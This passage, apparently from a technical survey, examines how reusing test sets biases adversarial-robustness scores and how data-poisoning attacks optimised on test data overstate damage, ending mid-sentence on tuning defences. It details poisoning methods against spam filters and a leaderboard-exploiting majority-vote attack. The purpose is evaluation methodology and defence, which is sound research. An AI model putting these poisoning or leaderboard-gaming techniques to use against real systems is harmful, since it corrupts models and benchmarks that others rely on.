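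Chance can affect robust accuracy more than ordinary accuracy. Two models with 70% robust accuracy would disagree on 42% of inputs if their errors were independent, compared with 6% for two models at 96.8%. Mania and colleagues studied only ordinary accuracy, so how often adversarially trained models disagree is an open question. Anyone with the models could measure this by recording which images each one classifies correctly under attack.

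### When earlier scores guide later models

All these formulas assume a set of candidates fixed in advance. In practice, researchers look at a score, change something and try again. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) describes this as adaptive data analysis, in which an analyst asks a series of questions about one dataset and each question may depend on the earlier answers. Standard guarantees can then fail even though the data never change.

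Blum and Hardt use a deliberately crude attack on a competition leaderboard to show how much an analyst could gain from its scores. The task has two classes, and the leaderboard reports the accuracy of any list of labels. The attacker submits $k$ random lists, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each test input. Each kept list agrees with the true labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

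The resulting bias grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. With $n = 4{,}000$ test inputs and $k = 400$ random lists, a rough calculation puts the final score about 7 points above chance, compared with 2.3 points for the best single list. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels and used 4,000 of them for the leaderboard. The final list scored well on those 4,000 but stayed at chance on the other 8,000, because the attacker had learned nothing about classification.

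### Xu and Liu's bound for robust accuracy

*Characterization of Overfitting in Robust Multiclass Classification* (Xu and Liu, 2023) studies the same question for robust accuracy. An algorithm sees $n$ test inputs but not their labels, which are drawn uniformly at random from $m$ classes. It may submit $k$ classifiers one after another, and it learns each one's exact robust accuracy on the test set before submitting the next. It then outputs a final classifier. Let $h(k,n,m)$ be the highest expected robust accuracy on the test set that any such algorithm can achieve.

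With no queries, the best possible value is $1/m$, the accuracy of guessing. Because the labels are random, no classifier can do better than $1/m$ on fresh inputs either, so anything above it is overfitting. Xu and Liu prove that for $k$ below roughly $n/m$,

$$\Phi\left[\frac1m+\Omega\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{mn}}\right)\right]\le h(k,n,m)\le \frac1m+\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{mn}}\right),$$

and for larger $k$,

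$$\Phi\left[\frac1m+\tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)\right]\le h(k,n,m)\le \frac1m+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{k}{n}\right).$$

The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times", $O$ means "at most some constant times", and a tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted. The factor $\Phi$, which is at most 1, depends on the distribution of the inputs.

The proof of the upper bound counts possible conversations. First, it replaces each classifier with one that returns a special "always wrong" answer wherever an allowed alteration could change the label. The ordinary accuracy of the new classifier equals the robust accuracy of the old one, so tools for ordinary accuracy apply. Now fix the $k$ scores that the algorithm receives. Its final classifier no longer depends on the hidden labels, and the probability that it beats chance by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

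$$\exp\left(-\frac{mn\varepsilon^2}{2+m\varepsilon}\right).$$

This is a Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that an average of independent terms strays far from its mean. Each score can take only $n+1$ values, so there are at most $(n+1)^k$ possible sequences of scores. Multiplying the Chernoff bound by this count bounds the probability that any sequence leads to a classifier that beats chance by more than $\varepsilon$. The two regimes come from the denominator. When $m\varepsilon$ is small, the exponent grows with $\varepsilon^2$, which produces the square root, and when $m\varepsilon$ is large, it grows with $\varepsilon$, which produces $k/n$.

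Xu and Liu prove the lower bound by constructing algorithms that overfit. For small $k$, the algorithm divides the test inputs into $k-1$ blocks. Its first classifier labels everything "2", and each later one switches one more block to "1". If the score rises, that block contains more ones than twos. The final classifier gives each block whichever of the two labels is more common in it. A block of $n/k$ inputs contains about $n/(km)$ of each label, give or take $\sqrt{n/(km)}$, so picking the more common label gains roughly $\sqrt{n/(km)}$ correct answers. Over $k$ blocks the gain is about $\sqrt{nk/m}$ answers, or $\sqrt{k/(mn)}$ as a share of the test set.

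For large $k$, the algorithm gives random labels to a limited number of inputs in every query. For each of these inputs and each possible label, it adds up the scores of the queries that gave the input that label. The correct label tends to have the highest total because it raised each of those scores. The number of labels the algorithm can recover grows in proportion to $k$.

Both constructions extend the labels of the test inputs to a classifier for all inputs by giving any other point the label of its nearest test input. This divides the input space into regions, one around each test input, and an adversarial alteration can change a point's label by pushing it across a border between regions. $\Phi$ is the smallest probability, over all possible test sets, that a random point stays nearest to the same test input under every allowed alteration. (The printed formula integrates over the neighbourhood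 of the borders, which would give the opposite, but the proofs use the meaning given here.) $\Phi$ falls as the test set grows, because the regions shrink. If $\Phi$ is close to 1, robust accuracy is about as easy to overfit as ordinary accuracy, but if it is close to 0, the lower bound drops below chance and no longer guarantees that any overfitting is possible. Xu and Liu do not estimate $\Phi$ for any real dataset.

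For small $k$, the upper bound with its constants is

$$h(k,n,m)\le \frac1m+\frac1n+2\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln(n+1)}{nm}}.$$

CIFAR-10's test set has $n=10{,}000$ images in $m=10$ classes. For $k=50$ queries, just under this regime's limit of about 54, the square root is $\sqrt{51\times 9.21/100{,}000}=0.0685$. The bound is $0.1+0.0001+2(0.0685)\approx 0.237$, so 50 queries can raise robust accuracy to at most about 14 percentage points above chance.

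The true maximum could be much lower. With $\Phi=1$, the lower bound guarantees only 0.3 points for the same numbers. Estimating the block algorithm's gain directly, without the simplifications in the proof, gives about 1.2 points. Keeping the best of 50 random guessers would gain 0.7 points. The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate with $k$, but at this size their constants leave a range from 0.3 to 14 points.

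Gaining even 1.2 points would require an algorithm built to exploit the scores. A research team that trains 50 defences fits models to the training set and uses the scores to decide what to try next, so it has far less freedom to match the test labels than an algorithm that relabels blocks of test images. The bound is a worst case for what 50 exact scores could reveal, and should not be used to correct a published result.

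Having more classes also offers some protection. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) found in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that, in a simulation with 100,000 test points, the number of queries needed to produce a given bias grew slightly faster than the number of classes.

### What freshly collected test sets show

The most direct way to measure how much a research community has overfitted a test set is to collect a new one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which had been heavily used for almost a decade. They drew 2,000 new images from CIFAR-10's original source and 10,000 from ImageNet's, followed the original labelling procedures closely, and tested a wide range of published models on the new images.

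Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. To interpret the drop, they divide it into three parts. With $L_S$ for the error on the old test set, $L_{S'}$ for the error on the new one, and $L_{\mathcal D}$ and $L_{\mathcal D'}$ for the true errors on the distributions behind them,

$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_{\mathcal D})+(L_{\mathcal D}-L_{\mathcal D'})+(L_{\mathcal D'}-L_{S'}).$$

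The first part is overfitting from reusing the test set. The second arises if the new images are harder. The third is sampling noise, which is too small to explain such large drops.

Comparing many models separates the first part from the second. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set, so if reuse were to blame, their gains should shrink on the new images. The opposite happened. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy followed the line

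$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.69\times\text{old accuracy}-72.7,$$

with both accuracies in per cent, so each point of progress on the old images was worth 1.69 points on the new ones. The best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an old method based on random features fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. On ImageNet the slope was 1.11, and the order of the models hardly changed on either dataset. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier report on the CIFAR-10 experiment, also concluded that tuning on the test error had not caused overfitting.

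Harder images are a plausible cause of the drop. Recht and colleagues built three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. The sets differed in how consistently annotators had matched the images to their classes. The models' average accuracy varied by 14 points across the three sets, and on the set with the most consistently matched images it was about 2 points higher than on the original test set.

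Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse might have inflated all the scores by a roughly constant amount, which would not affect the slope. The new test sets are also too small to reveal slight overfitting. With 2,000 images, the 95% intervals extend about one point either way, so a bias of 0.2 or 0.3 points, the size that selecting the best of 20 related models would produce, could easily go unnoticed. The results still rule out overfitting so severe that years of progress exist only on the test set.

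Competition data also show little sign of overfitting. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. The teams saw their scores on 3,600 test examples, while Kaggle based the final ranking on hidden scores from another 8,400. Among the top 50 submissions, the visible scores were slightly worse than the hidden ones, whereas overfitting would have made them better. The difference was no larger than a random split of the examples would produce.

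### Has anyone repeated this for robust accuracy?

Recht and colleagues included one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, and its result fell almost exactly on the line through the other models' results. That result appears to concern accuracy on unaltered images, and one model cannot show a trend.

Croce and colleagues attacked the models in RobustBench's public collection on several variants of CIFAR-10, including CIFAR-10.1, the new test set from Recht's team. Models that were more robust on the original images were generally more robust on the variants too. This correlation would have been weak if the leaderboard's progress had come mostly from reusing the test set.

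*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the largest study of this kind, tested 706 models on new or modified images, including CIFAR-10.1 and the new ImageNet test set. For most kinds of change, a linear fit to robust accuracy on the original images explained over 90% of the variation in robust accuracy on the new ones. But the most robust models also lost the most robust accuracy. Averaged over all the changes, the top CIFAR-10 model fell from 70.7% to 44.4% and a much weaker one fell from 43.3% to 25.3%, so the gap between them shrank from 27 points to 19.

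Recht's team looked for shrinking gains as a sign of overfitting, but here they have a simpler explanation. Half of that average comes from images with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions, and only an eighth comes from CIFAR-10.1. A model can lose robustness on foggy images even if nobody has overfitted the test set. Li and colleagues set out to study changes in the data rather than reuse of the test set.

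A proper repeat would plot robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 against robust accuracy on the original test set and check whether recent defences fall below the line fitted to earlier ones. Detecting small effects would take more than the 2,000 images in CIFAR-10.1, since a robust accuracy of 70% measured on that many images has a 95% interval of about two points either way. For now, the best direct evidence of tuning bias in robust accuracy comes from comparisons within a single study, such as the 0.2-point gap that Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found between checkpoints chosen on test data and on validation data.

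### RobustBench as a shared test set

RobustBench's independent evaluations guard against weak attacks and scoring mistakes, but not against repeated use of the test set. Every CIFAR-10 entry is scored on the same public test images, and for ImageNet, Croce and colleagues published which 5,000 images they use. Anyone can download the evaluation code, run AutoAttack on these images and adjust a defence as often as their computing resources allow. New entries must come with a public paper, keep to certain types of model and normally supply the trained network, but these requirements don't cover how many versions the team scored before submitting.

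Small differences on the leaderboard therefore deserve caution. Li and colleagues ranked models using a faster attack on the original CIFAR-10 test set, and the models in sixth, seventh and eighth place scored 66.2%, 66.0% and 65.8%. If two such models give different results on 10% of the 10,000 images, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.3 points, so chance alone could reverse their order. A team that picked the best of 20 closely related versions could have gained a similar amount.

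The attack's randomness adds much less uncertainty than the choice of test images. Croce and colleagues evaluated four models with four random seeds each, and the standard deviation of each model's robust accuracy was less than 0.02 points. Rerunning the attack therefore does almost nothing to reduce the uncertainty. Many of the models are public, so anyone can instead compare two of them image by image and compute the paired standard error.

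Reuse affects attacks as well. Croce and colleagues warn that researchers have tested new attacks so often on the same two well-known defences that some attacks may have overfitted to them. On one of those defences, the best attack beat the second best by 0.03 percentage points, or three images in 10,000. Croce and colleagues recommend comparing attacks on many models.

### The Ladder and other remedies

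The simplest remedy is to use a new test set after every adaptive step, but this is expensive. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the number of examples needed for $T$ steps if every score is to be within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability $1-\delta$:

$$\frac{T\ln(2T/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 50 steps, this requires 1.9 million labelled examples to keep the estimates within one percentage point of the true values with 95% probability. If all 50 models were fixed in advance, a single test set of 38,000 examples would be enough.

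To reveal less to participants, Blum and Hardt propose the Ladder mechanism, which keeps a record of the lowest error each participant has achieved. When a new model arrives, the host computes its error on the hidden labels. If this error is lower than the record by more than a fixed margin $\eta$, the host rounds it to a multiple of $\eta$, announces it, and makes it the new record. Otherwise the host repeats the old record, and the participant learns only that the model was not a clear improvement.

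Like Xu and Liu's proof, the proof that the Ladder works relies on counting the possible sequences of answers. An ordinary leaderboard can produce up to $(n+1)^k$ sequences. Under the Ladder, the record can improve only about $1/\eta$ times, so a participant has far fewer sequences to exploit. With a suitable margin $\eta$, the error of the announced record is at most of the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, however the participant chooses the models. An ordinary leaderboard's error grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$ under the majority-vote attack.

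The Ladder's advantage appears only after many submissions. Ignoring constants, with $n=10{,}000$ test examples and $k=50$ submissions, the Ladder's limit is about 0.11 and the ordinary leaderboard's rate is 0.07. With 1,000 submissions, the Ladder's limit is 0.12 and the ordinary leaderboard's rate is 0.32. The Ladder's guarantee also covers only the best result so far, so a participant never gets an accurate score for a model that failed to improve on it.

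A second version sets the margin automatically. The host takes the difference between the new model and the record holder on each test input, computes the standard deviation $s$ of these differences, and announces an improvement only if it exceeds the paired standard error, $s/\sqrt n$. If the two models disagree on 4% of 10,000 inputs, the new one must score about 0.2 points higher. When Blum and Hardt reran the Kaggle photo contest under this rule, only a few neighbouring places in the top ten changed.

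The Ladder's mathematics would apply unchanged to robust accuracy, since each test input still yields a 0 or a 1. The host would need a copy of each model to run the attack, and RobustBench already collects most of the models it lists. The main obstacle is that CIFAR-10's test labels are public, so participants can compute exact scores themselves. A robustness leaderboard that used the Ladder would need newly collected images that the host keeps private.

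It would also have to stop participants from opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples needed to keep the Ladder's error within $\varepsilon$ against someone with $M$ accounts grows like $M/\varepsilon^3$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Researchers may already follow a loose version of the Ladder. Blum and Hardt point out that an analyst who uses the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is in effect running the Ladder. This practice and the similarity of the models could help explain why the fresh test sets revealed so little overfitting. Recht and colleagues mention both explanations but found little evidence to favour either.

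## Poisoning attacks optimised on the test set

The best-of-$k$ formulas apply when someone builds several candidates and picks one by its test score. An attacker who optimises poison on the test set goes further by adjusting it step by step to raise the error on those particular inputs. No simple formula gives the resulting bias. The most direct evidence of its size comes from Koh and colleagues, who ran the same three attacks with and without the test set.

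### Two nested problems

Indiscriminate poisoning involves two optimisation problems, one inside the other. The defender fits a model with parameters $\theta$ to the clean training set $D$ plus the poison $P$. The attacker chooses $P$ so that the fitted model does as badly as possible on an evaluation set $E$:

$$\max_{P}\;L\big(\hat\theta(P);E\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \hat\theta(P)=\arg\min_{\theta}\Big[L(\theta;D\cup P)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2\Big].$$

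Here $L(\theta;S)$ is the average loss on a dataset $S$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the defender penalises large parameters. The attacker may add only a limited number of points, usually a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of the size of $D$.

The attacker can influence $\theta$ only through the training data, so each change to $P$ requires working out which model the defender would then learn. To improve a poison point $\tilde x$ with label $\tilde y$, the attacker needs the rate at which the loss on $E$ changes as the point moves. For smooth losses, Koh and colleagues use a standard formula, which up to a constant factor is

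$$\frac{\partial L(\hat\theta;E)}{\partial\tilde x}=-\,g_E^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2\ell(\hat\theta;\tilde x,\tilde y)}{\partial\theta\,\partial\tilde x}.$$

The last factor describes how moving the point changes the gradient it contributes during training. The inverse of $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, converts this change into a shift in the fitted parameters. The gradient of the loss averaged over $E$, $g_E$, converts that shift into a change in the loss on $E$.

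The evaluation set enters this formula only through $g_E$, so the only difference in code between an attack that leaks test data and one that doesn't can be the dataset passed to one function. SecML's tutorial on 300 random points apparently leaked test data this way when a repeated split made the validation and test sets identical.

The evaluator normally reports the error on the test set, whichever set $E$ the attacker optimises on. The quantity that this error estimates depends on the attacker's choice of $E$.

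| Attack optimised on | What the error on the test set estimates |
|---|---|
| Clean training data | Damage to fresh inputs by an attacker who has only the training data |
| Separate validation data | Damage to fresh inputs by an attacker who also has a sample of similar inputs |
| The test data | Damage to a fixed batch of inputs that the attacker had in advance |

### Validation data as a stand-in

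Biggio, Nelson and Laskov introduced gradient-based poisoning in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), using a separate validation set to optimise the attack. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) describes the method as repeatedly computing the gradient of the validation loss and moving the attack point along it to raise the test error. For a support vector machine, the attacker can calculate exactly how a small movement of the point changes the fitted boundary.

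Such an exact calculation takes too much computation for deep networks. Muñoz-González and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, approximated it by training for a limited number of steps and differentiating back through them. Lu and colleagues cite this paper for the two-level problem, which they write with a validation set in the attacker's objective.

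The practice continues in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that predict a number, such as a house price, rather than a class. In an indiscriminate attack, $E$ is a validation set that represents the clean data, and in a targeted attack, it is the set of inputs the attacker has chosen. The experiment on loan interest rates uses 3,361 training, 1,008 validation and 2,353 test examples. The paper averages all results over ten random splits.

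The attacker can learn from a validation set which kinds of input are easy to damage, but not which individual inputs the evaluator will use, so the poisoned model's test error remains unbiased.

Lu and colleagues' three levels of attacker knowledge fit this scheme only loosely. They place the work of Biggio's, Muñoz-González's and Koh's teams at the middle level, where the attacker lacks only the test data. But the attacker in Koh's main experiments sees the test set, and so belongs at the strongest level by Lu's own definition.

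The middle level also does not specify where the attacker's validation data come from. The attacker could collect a separate sample, or hold back part of the known training data and simulate a defender who trains on the rest. A paper should state which, because a real attacker might not be able to collect more labelled data.

Some attackers use no held-out data. Costa and colleagues set $E$ to the clean training data and attack logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. They try five random starting points and keep the poison that gives the highest loss on the clean training data. On Spambase, one of their datasets, they use 30% of the 4,601 emails for training. Adding 5% poison lowered test accuracy by 26.0 percentage points on average, so an attack can do severe damage without held-out data, at least when the defender doesn't filter out suspicious training points.

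The experiment also shows why the attacker's objective is a poor measure of damage. When Costa and colleagues raised the amount of poison from 5% to 20%, the total loss on the clean training emails rose from about 908 to 998, but the drop in test accuracy grew only from 26.0 to 26.7 points. With about 1,380 training emails, the loss per email rose from 0.66 to 0.72. A classifier that gives every email a 50% chance of being spam has a loss of 0.69, so the model was already close to useless at 5% poison. Its probabilities could still get worse without changing many of its yes-or-no decisions.

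### How Koh, Steinhardt and Liang used the test set

Koh and colleagues use the test set as $E$. Their Enron spam dataset has 4,137 training emails and 1,035 test emails, each represented by 5,116 word counts. A linear support vector machine trained on the clean emails misclassifies about 3% of the test set. The attacker may add poisoned emails equal to 3% of the training set, or about 124 emails.

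The defender uses one of five filters to discard 5% of each class. For example, one filter removes emails far from the average of their class, and another removes those far from their nearest neighbours. The attacker does not know which filter the defender will use, so the researchers run the attack against each filter separately and score it by the smallest of the five increases in test error.

The three attacks use the test set to different degrees. The *influence attack* follows the gradient formula above, with $g_E$ computed on the test emails at every step. It needs only two distinct poison emails, one for each class, which it copies many times. Koh and colleagues prove that, for this type of classifier and a fixed filter of a suitable shape, two distinct points can achieve anything that more distinct points could. The copies also get past the nearest-neighbour filter because each one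 has close neighbours.

The *KKT attack* works backwards from a decoy, a bad model that the attacker wants the defender to learn. (It is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the equations that hold at the solution of a constrained optimisation problem.) To build the decoy, the attacker takes the test emails on which the clean classifier has the highest loss, flips their labels, adds several copies of them to the clean training data and trains on the result. The attacker repeats this with different loss cut-offs and numbers of copies, and keeps the decoy that leads to the highest test loss.

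The attacker then looks for poison emails that would make the defender's training end at the decoy. There, the poison's effect on the parameters must cancel the combined effect of the clean data and the penalty on large parameters. The attacker solves this problem for each division of the poison between spam and legitimate mail and keeps the solution with the highest test error. The KKT attack thus uses the test set to build the decoys, to choose between them and to divide the poison.

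The *min-max attack* replaces the test loss with the loss on the defender's training data, both clean and poisoned. The attacker then maximises the same loss that the defender minimises, which makes the problem much easier to solve. The attack repeatedly adds the permitted email that the current model fits worst. It uses the test set mainly through the decoy model, which it needs in order to exclude poison emails that a filter would catch.

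### How much damage remains without the test set

Koh and colleagues then repeated the three attacks with the clean training data in place of the test set. The table shows the resulting error on the test emails. Its last column gives the share of the added error that remains,

$$\frac{e_{\text{unknown}}-3.0}{e_{\text{known}}-3.0},$$

where 3.0 is the error in per cent without poison.

| Attack | Test set known | Test set unknown | Drop in points | Share of added error that remains |
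|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% | 7.4 | 52% |
| KKT | 22.6% | 16.5% | 6.1 | 69% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% | 4.7 | 77% |

The paper's main conclusion still holds, since an attacker who has never seen the test emails can raise the error from 3% to 19% with 3% poison, despite the filters. But the headline figure of 24% overstates what that attacker achieves. Min-max's lead over the influence attack also grows, from 5.4 points with the test set to 8.1 points without it.

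Koh and colleagues attribute the influence attack's larger loss to its direct use of the test loss, which lets it overfit the test set more strongly. This is plausible because there are about five times as many word counts as test emails, so some words probably occur in only a handful of those emails. An attack that follows the test gradient can exploit such words, although they would matter little in other mail. The min-max attack works mainly on the training loss, so it has less opportunity to do this.

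Choosing between finished attacks cannot explain drops of this size. With 1,035 emails and an error of 22.6%, one standard error is 1.3 points. By the best-of-$k$ formula, picking the best of 20 equally good attacks would add at most about 2.4 points, and picking the best of 1,000 would add about 4.2. The KKT attack lost 6.1 points, so most of its loss must come from something other than the final choice, such as training the decoys on mislabelled test emails.

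The drops are unlikely to be due to chance. The standard error of each drop would be largest if the two poisoned classifiers never misclassified the same email, and even then it would be only about 2 points. The ranking of the attacks by the size of their drops is less certain, because the drops differ by less than 3 points and come from a single dataset.

Access to the test set does not guarantee a strong attack, either. Koh and colleagues also tried an attack that picks test emails, flips their labels and adds them to the training data, but it was much weaker than the other three.

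### Why training data is an imperfect substitute

The comparison changes two things at once. The attacker loses the test set, but also has to optimise on emails that the defender's model was trained on. If $e_{\text{fresh}}$ is the test error after an attack optimised on fresh validation emails, the drop splits into two parts:

$$e_{\text{known}}-e_{\text{unknown}}=\underbrace{(e_{\text{known}}-e_{\text{fresh}})}_{\text{leakage}}+\underbrace{(e_{\text{fresh}}-e_{\text{unknown}})}_{\text{cost of reusing training data}}.$$

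Koh and colleagues did not measure $e_{\text{fresh}}$. They expect optimising on validation data to work better than optimising on training data, and slightly worse than optimising on the test set. If so, the drops in the table are upper limits on the effect of leakage, and the true remaining shares are higher than 52%, 69% and 77%.

The mathematics of training suggests that the cost of reusing training data could be considerable for the influence attack. Where the defender's training ends, all the pulls on the parameters cancel. With $g_D$ and $g_P$ for the average loss gradients on the clean data and the poison, this means

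$$g_D=-\,\varepsilon\,g_P-(1+\varepsilon)\,\lambda\hat\theta.$$

An attacker who sets $E=D$ uses this $g_D$ in the gradient formula. Because training has balanced out everything else, $g_D$ reflects only the poison's effect on the parameters and the penalty on large parameters. Fresh emails would also show where the model generalises badly, which helps an attacker whether or not those emails are the test set. Some of the influence attack's 7.4-point drop may therefore come from a poor training signal rather than from the loss of leaked information.

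Building the decoys from training emails causes a similar problem. Each email with a flipped label also appears in the clean data with its correct label, which partly cancels its effect. This would weaken both the KKT and min-max attacks.

A third run of each attack, optimised on emails in neither the training set nor the test set, would separate the two effects.

### Measuring both errors

Solla and Royset (2026), in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, report an experiment without this confound. They introduce a general method for nested optimisation problems and use poisoning as one of three examples. The defender fits a linear regression model with 50 features to 100 synthetic training examples. The attacker can change the target values of those examples within a fixed budget and tries to maximise the mean squared error on 100 known validation examples.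 Solla and Royset also measure the error on 300 test examples that the attack never uses.

| Attack | Validation error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method, 101 gradient samples per step | 16.8 | 13.4 | 3.4 |
| Main method, 5 gradient samples per step | 17.0 | 13.3 | 3.7 |
| Reformulated problem, 101 samples | 16.0 | 12.7 | 3.3 |
| Reformulated problem, 5 samples | 16.1 | 12.8 | 3.3 |
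| Best of 2,000 random changes | 11.3 | 10.7 | 0.6 |

Picking the best of 2,000 random changes by validation error produced a gap of only 0.6, while optimising the changes produced gaps of more than 3. The optimised attacks fitted the validation set much more closely, which is expected when the attacker can adjust 100 numbers to damage predictions on 100 examples. They also did more harm on the test set than the random search did.

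Solla and Royset give the error without poison only for the validation data, where it is 8.48. It should be similar on the test data, since both sets come from the same distribution and neither was used to fit the model. If it is the same, 59% of the main method's added error carries over to the test set, compared with 79% for the random search. These shares are rough, because the results are averages over only five synthetic datasets and a half-point difference in the clean test error would change them noticeably.

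The loss here is about as large as in the Enron experiment, even though the attacker optimised on fresh data, so reuse of training data is less likely to explain all of the Enron drops. But linear regression on 100 examples is very different from spam filtering, and a validation set this small is unusually easy to overfit.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also optimise their attacks on validation data, but they report only the test error. Their figures are free of this kind of leakage, but readers cannot tell how far the attacks overfitted the validation set. They could have reported the validation error without extra computation, because the attack already calculates it.

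### When a known test set is a fair assumption

Attackers sometimes have the exact inputs on which a model will be tested, as in the targeted attacks and fixed batches of mail discussed earlier. Public benchmarks are another example. Anyone can download the CIFAR-10 test images, so a saboteur who wanted other people's models to score badly on that benchmark could optimise poisoned training data against them directly. The saboteur would then be aiming to overfit those images, and the test error would accurately measure the damage.

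Koh and colleagues point out that their influence and KKT attacks rely on no assumption about where the test inputs come from, so an attacker could aim them at mail from a single sender. The min-max attack uses the training loss as a substitute for the test loss, so it works only if the test data resemble the training data. The influence attack might therefore be the better choice against a known and unusual set of inputs, even though it lost the most in the comparison above.

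A known test set is also appropriate when the aim is to prove a guarantee. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) uses the number of errors on a test set as an example of the attacker's objective. If a defender proves that no permitted poisoning can cause more than 50 errors on a given test set, the guarantee covers every attacker, including those who have never seen that set. On average over test sets, the proven worst case is at least as bad as the worst case on fresh inputs, so any bias overstates the damage. Gradient-based attacks lack this property because they may miss the most damaging poison.

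Outside such cases, the worst-case argument discussed earlier does not justify giving an indiscriminate attacker the test set.

### How to report the two figures

Researchers can measure both kinds of damage by dividing the held-out data into an attack set $A$ and a test set $T$. The attacker makes every choice on $A$, including the division of the poison between classes, the decoys, the restarts and the moment to stop. The evaluator then trains the defender's model once with the poison and once without it, and measures all four errors. With $e_S(P)$ for the error on a set $S$ after poisoning and $e_S(\varnothing)$ for the error without poison, the share of the damage that carries over to fresh inputs is

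$$\frac{e_T(P)-e_T(\varnothing)}{e_A(P)-e_A(\varnothing)}.$$

The error on $A$ measures the damage an attacker does to inputs they had in advance, and the error on $T$ measures the damage to inputs they did not have. The error on $A$ is not a true worst case, because the attacker's search is imperfect. Apart from sampling noise, the error on $T$ is a lower bound on the worst damage to fresh inputs, because an actual attack caused that error.

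Authors should also state the size of $A$, because a larger attack set is harder to overfit and narrows the gap between the two errors. When comparing attacks, they should give each one the same attack set. Otherwise an attack might appear to generalise better only because it had more data.

Splitting a small test set makes the error estimate less precise. Half of the Enron test set is about 518 emails, so a measured error of 20% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. To use all the data, researchers can run the attack twice, swapping the roles of the two halves, and average the errors measured on the half that each run did not use. This doubles the computing time, which matters little for the KKT attack, which reached 17% error on Enron in 27 seconds, but more for the influence attack, which took nearly five hours.

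For indiscriminate poisoning, a paper's abstract should give the error on $T$. In the Enron experiment, the closest available figure is 19%, not 24%.

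## Tuning defences against poisoning and backdoors

An attacker who optimises poison on the test set makes a model look weaker than it is. Defenders also have to choose settings, such as the strength of regularisation, the share of suspicious training points to discard, or how much of a network to prune. They would normally choose these on a validation set, but a defender who suspects poison in the training data can hardly trust a validation set drawn from the same source.

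### What a defender can tune on

The simplest option is cross-validation on the training data as they are. The defender divides the data into, say, five parts, trains on four, scores the model on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used once for validation. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, object that every split puts poisoned data in both the training and validation sets.

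A short calculation shows when this matters. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of poison in the validation part, $c$ a model's error on the clean points, and $q$ its error on the poison points, judged by the labels the attacker gave them. Cross-validation measures

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,c+\varepsilon\,q.$$

A model that resists the attack disagrees with the attacker's labels, so its $q$ is high. A model that has learned the poison has a low $q$. In the extreme case, where $q$ is 1 for the resistant model and 0 for the other, the resistant model wins only if its clean error is lower by more than

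$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose 16.6% of the points are poisoned. One setting has a clean error of 12% and fits all the poisoned points, and another has a clean error of 4% and fits none of them. Cross-validation on all the points gives the first setting an error of 10.0% and the second an error of 19.9%, so the defender picks the wrong setting.

Cross-validation fails when the poison does little damage relative to its share of the data, but it can work when the damage is large. In the Enron experiment, 3% poison raised the test error to as much as 24%. With so little poison, a resistant model needs a clean error only 3 points lower to be selected, so cross-validation would easily have selected a setting that held the error at 10%, if one existed. A backdoor is the worst case because it barely changes the clean error, so even a trace of poison in the validation data favours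 the model that has learned the backdoor.

Many experimenters instead tune the defence on the clean training data before they add the poison, as Koh and colleagues did. This gives the defender data that no real defender has, but the resulting setting is suited to unpoisoned data and can work poorly on poisoned data.

The remaining option is a small set of trusted data. A defender might be able to vouch for a few sources even if most of the data come from strangers. A few hundred trusted examples are usually too small a set to train a good model, but they can be enough to choose between models trained on the poisoned data.

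### Letting regularisation respond to the attack

Carnerero-Cano's team studied how much a trusted set helps when the defender uses it only to tune regularisation, the penalty on large model parameters. In the two-level problem of the previous section, the penalty strength $\lambda$ was a constant. Here the attacker's poison $P$ also affects which $\lambda$ the defender chooses. With $V$ for the trusted set and $\hat\theta(P,\lambda)$ for the model the defender would fit with poison $P$ and strength $\lambda$, the problem becomes

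$$\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{P}\;L\big(\hat\theta(P,\lambda);V\big).$$

The defender picks $\lambda$ to lower the loss on the trusted set, and the attacker picks $P$ to raise it. The search still updates the poison points by gradient ascent on this loss, but now also updates $\lambda$ by gradient descent.

Part of the result follows from the mathematics alone. Write $L(P,\lambda)$ for the loss on the trusted set and $\lambda_0$ for any strength fixed in advance. Then

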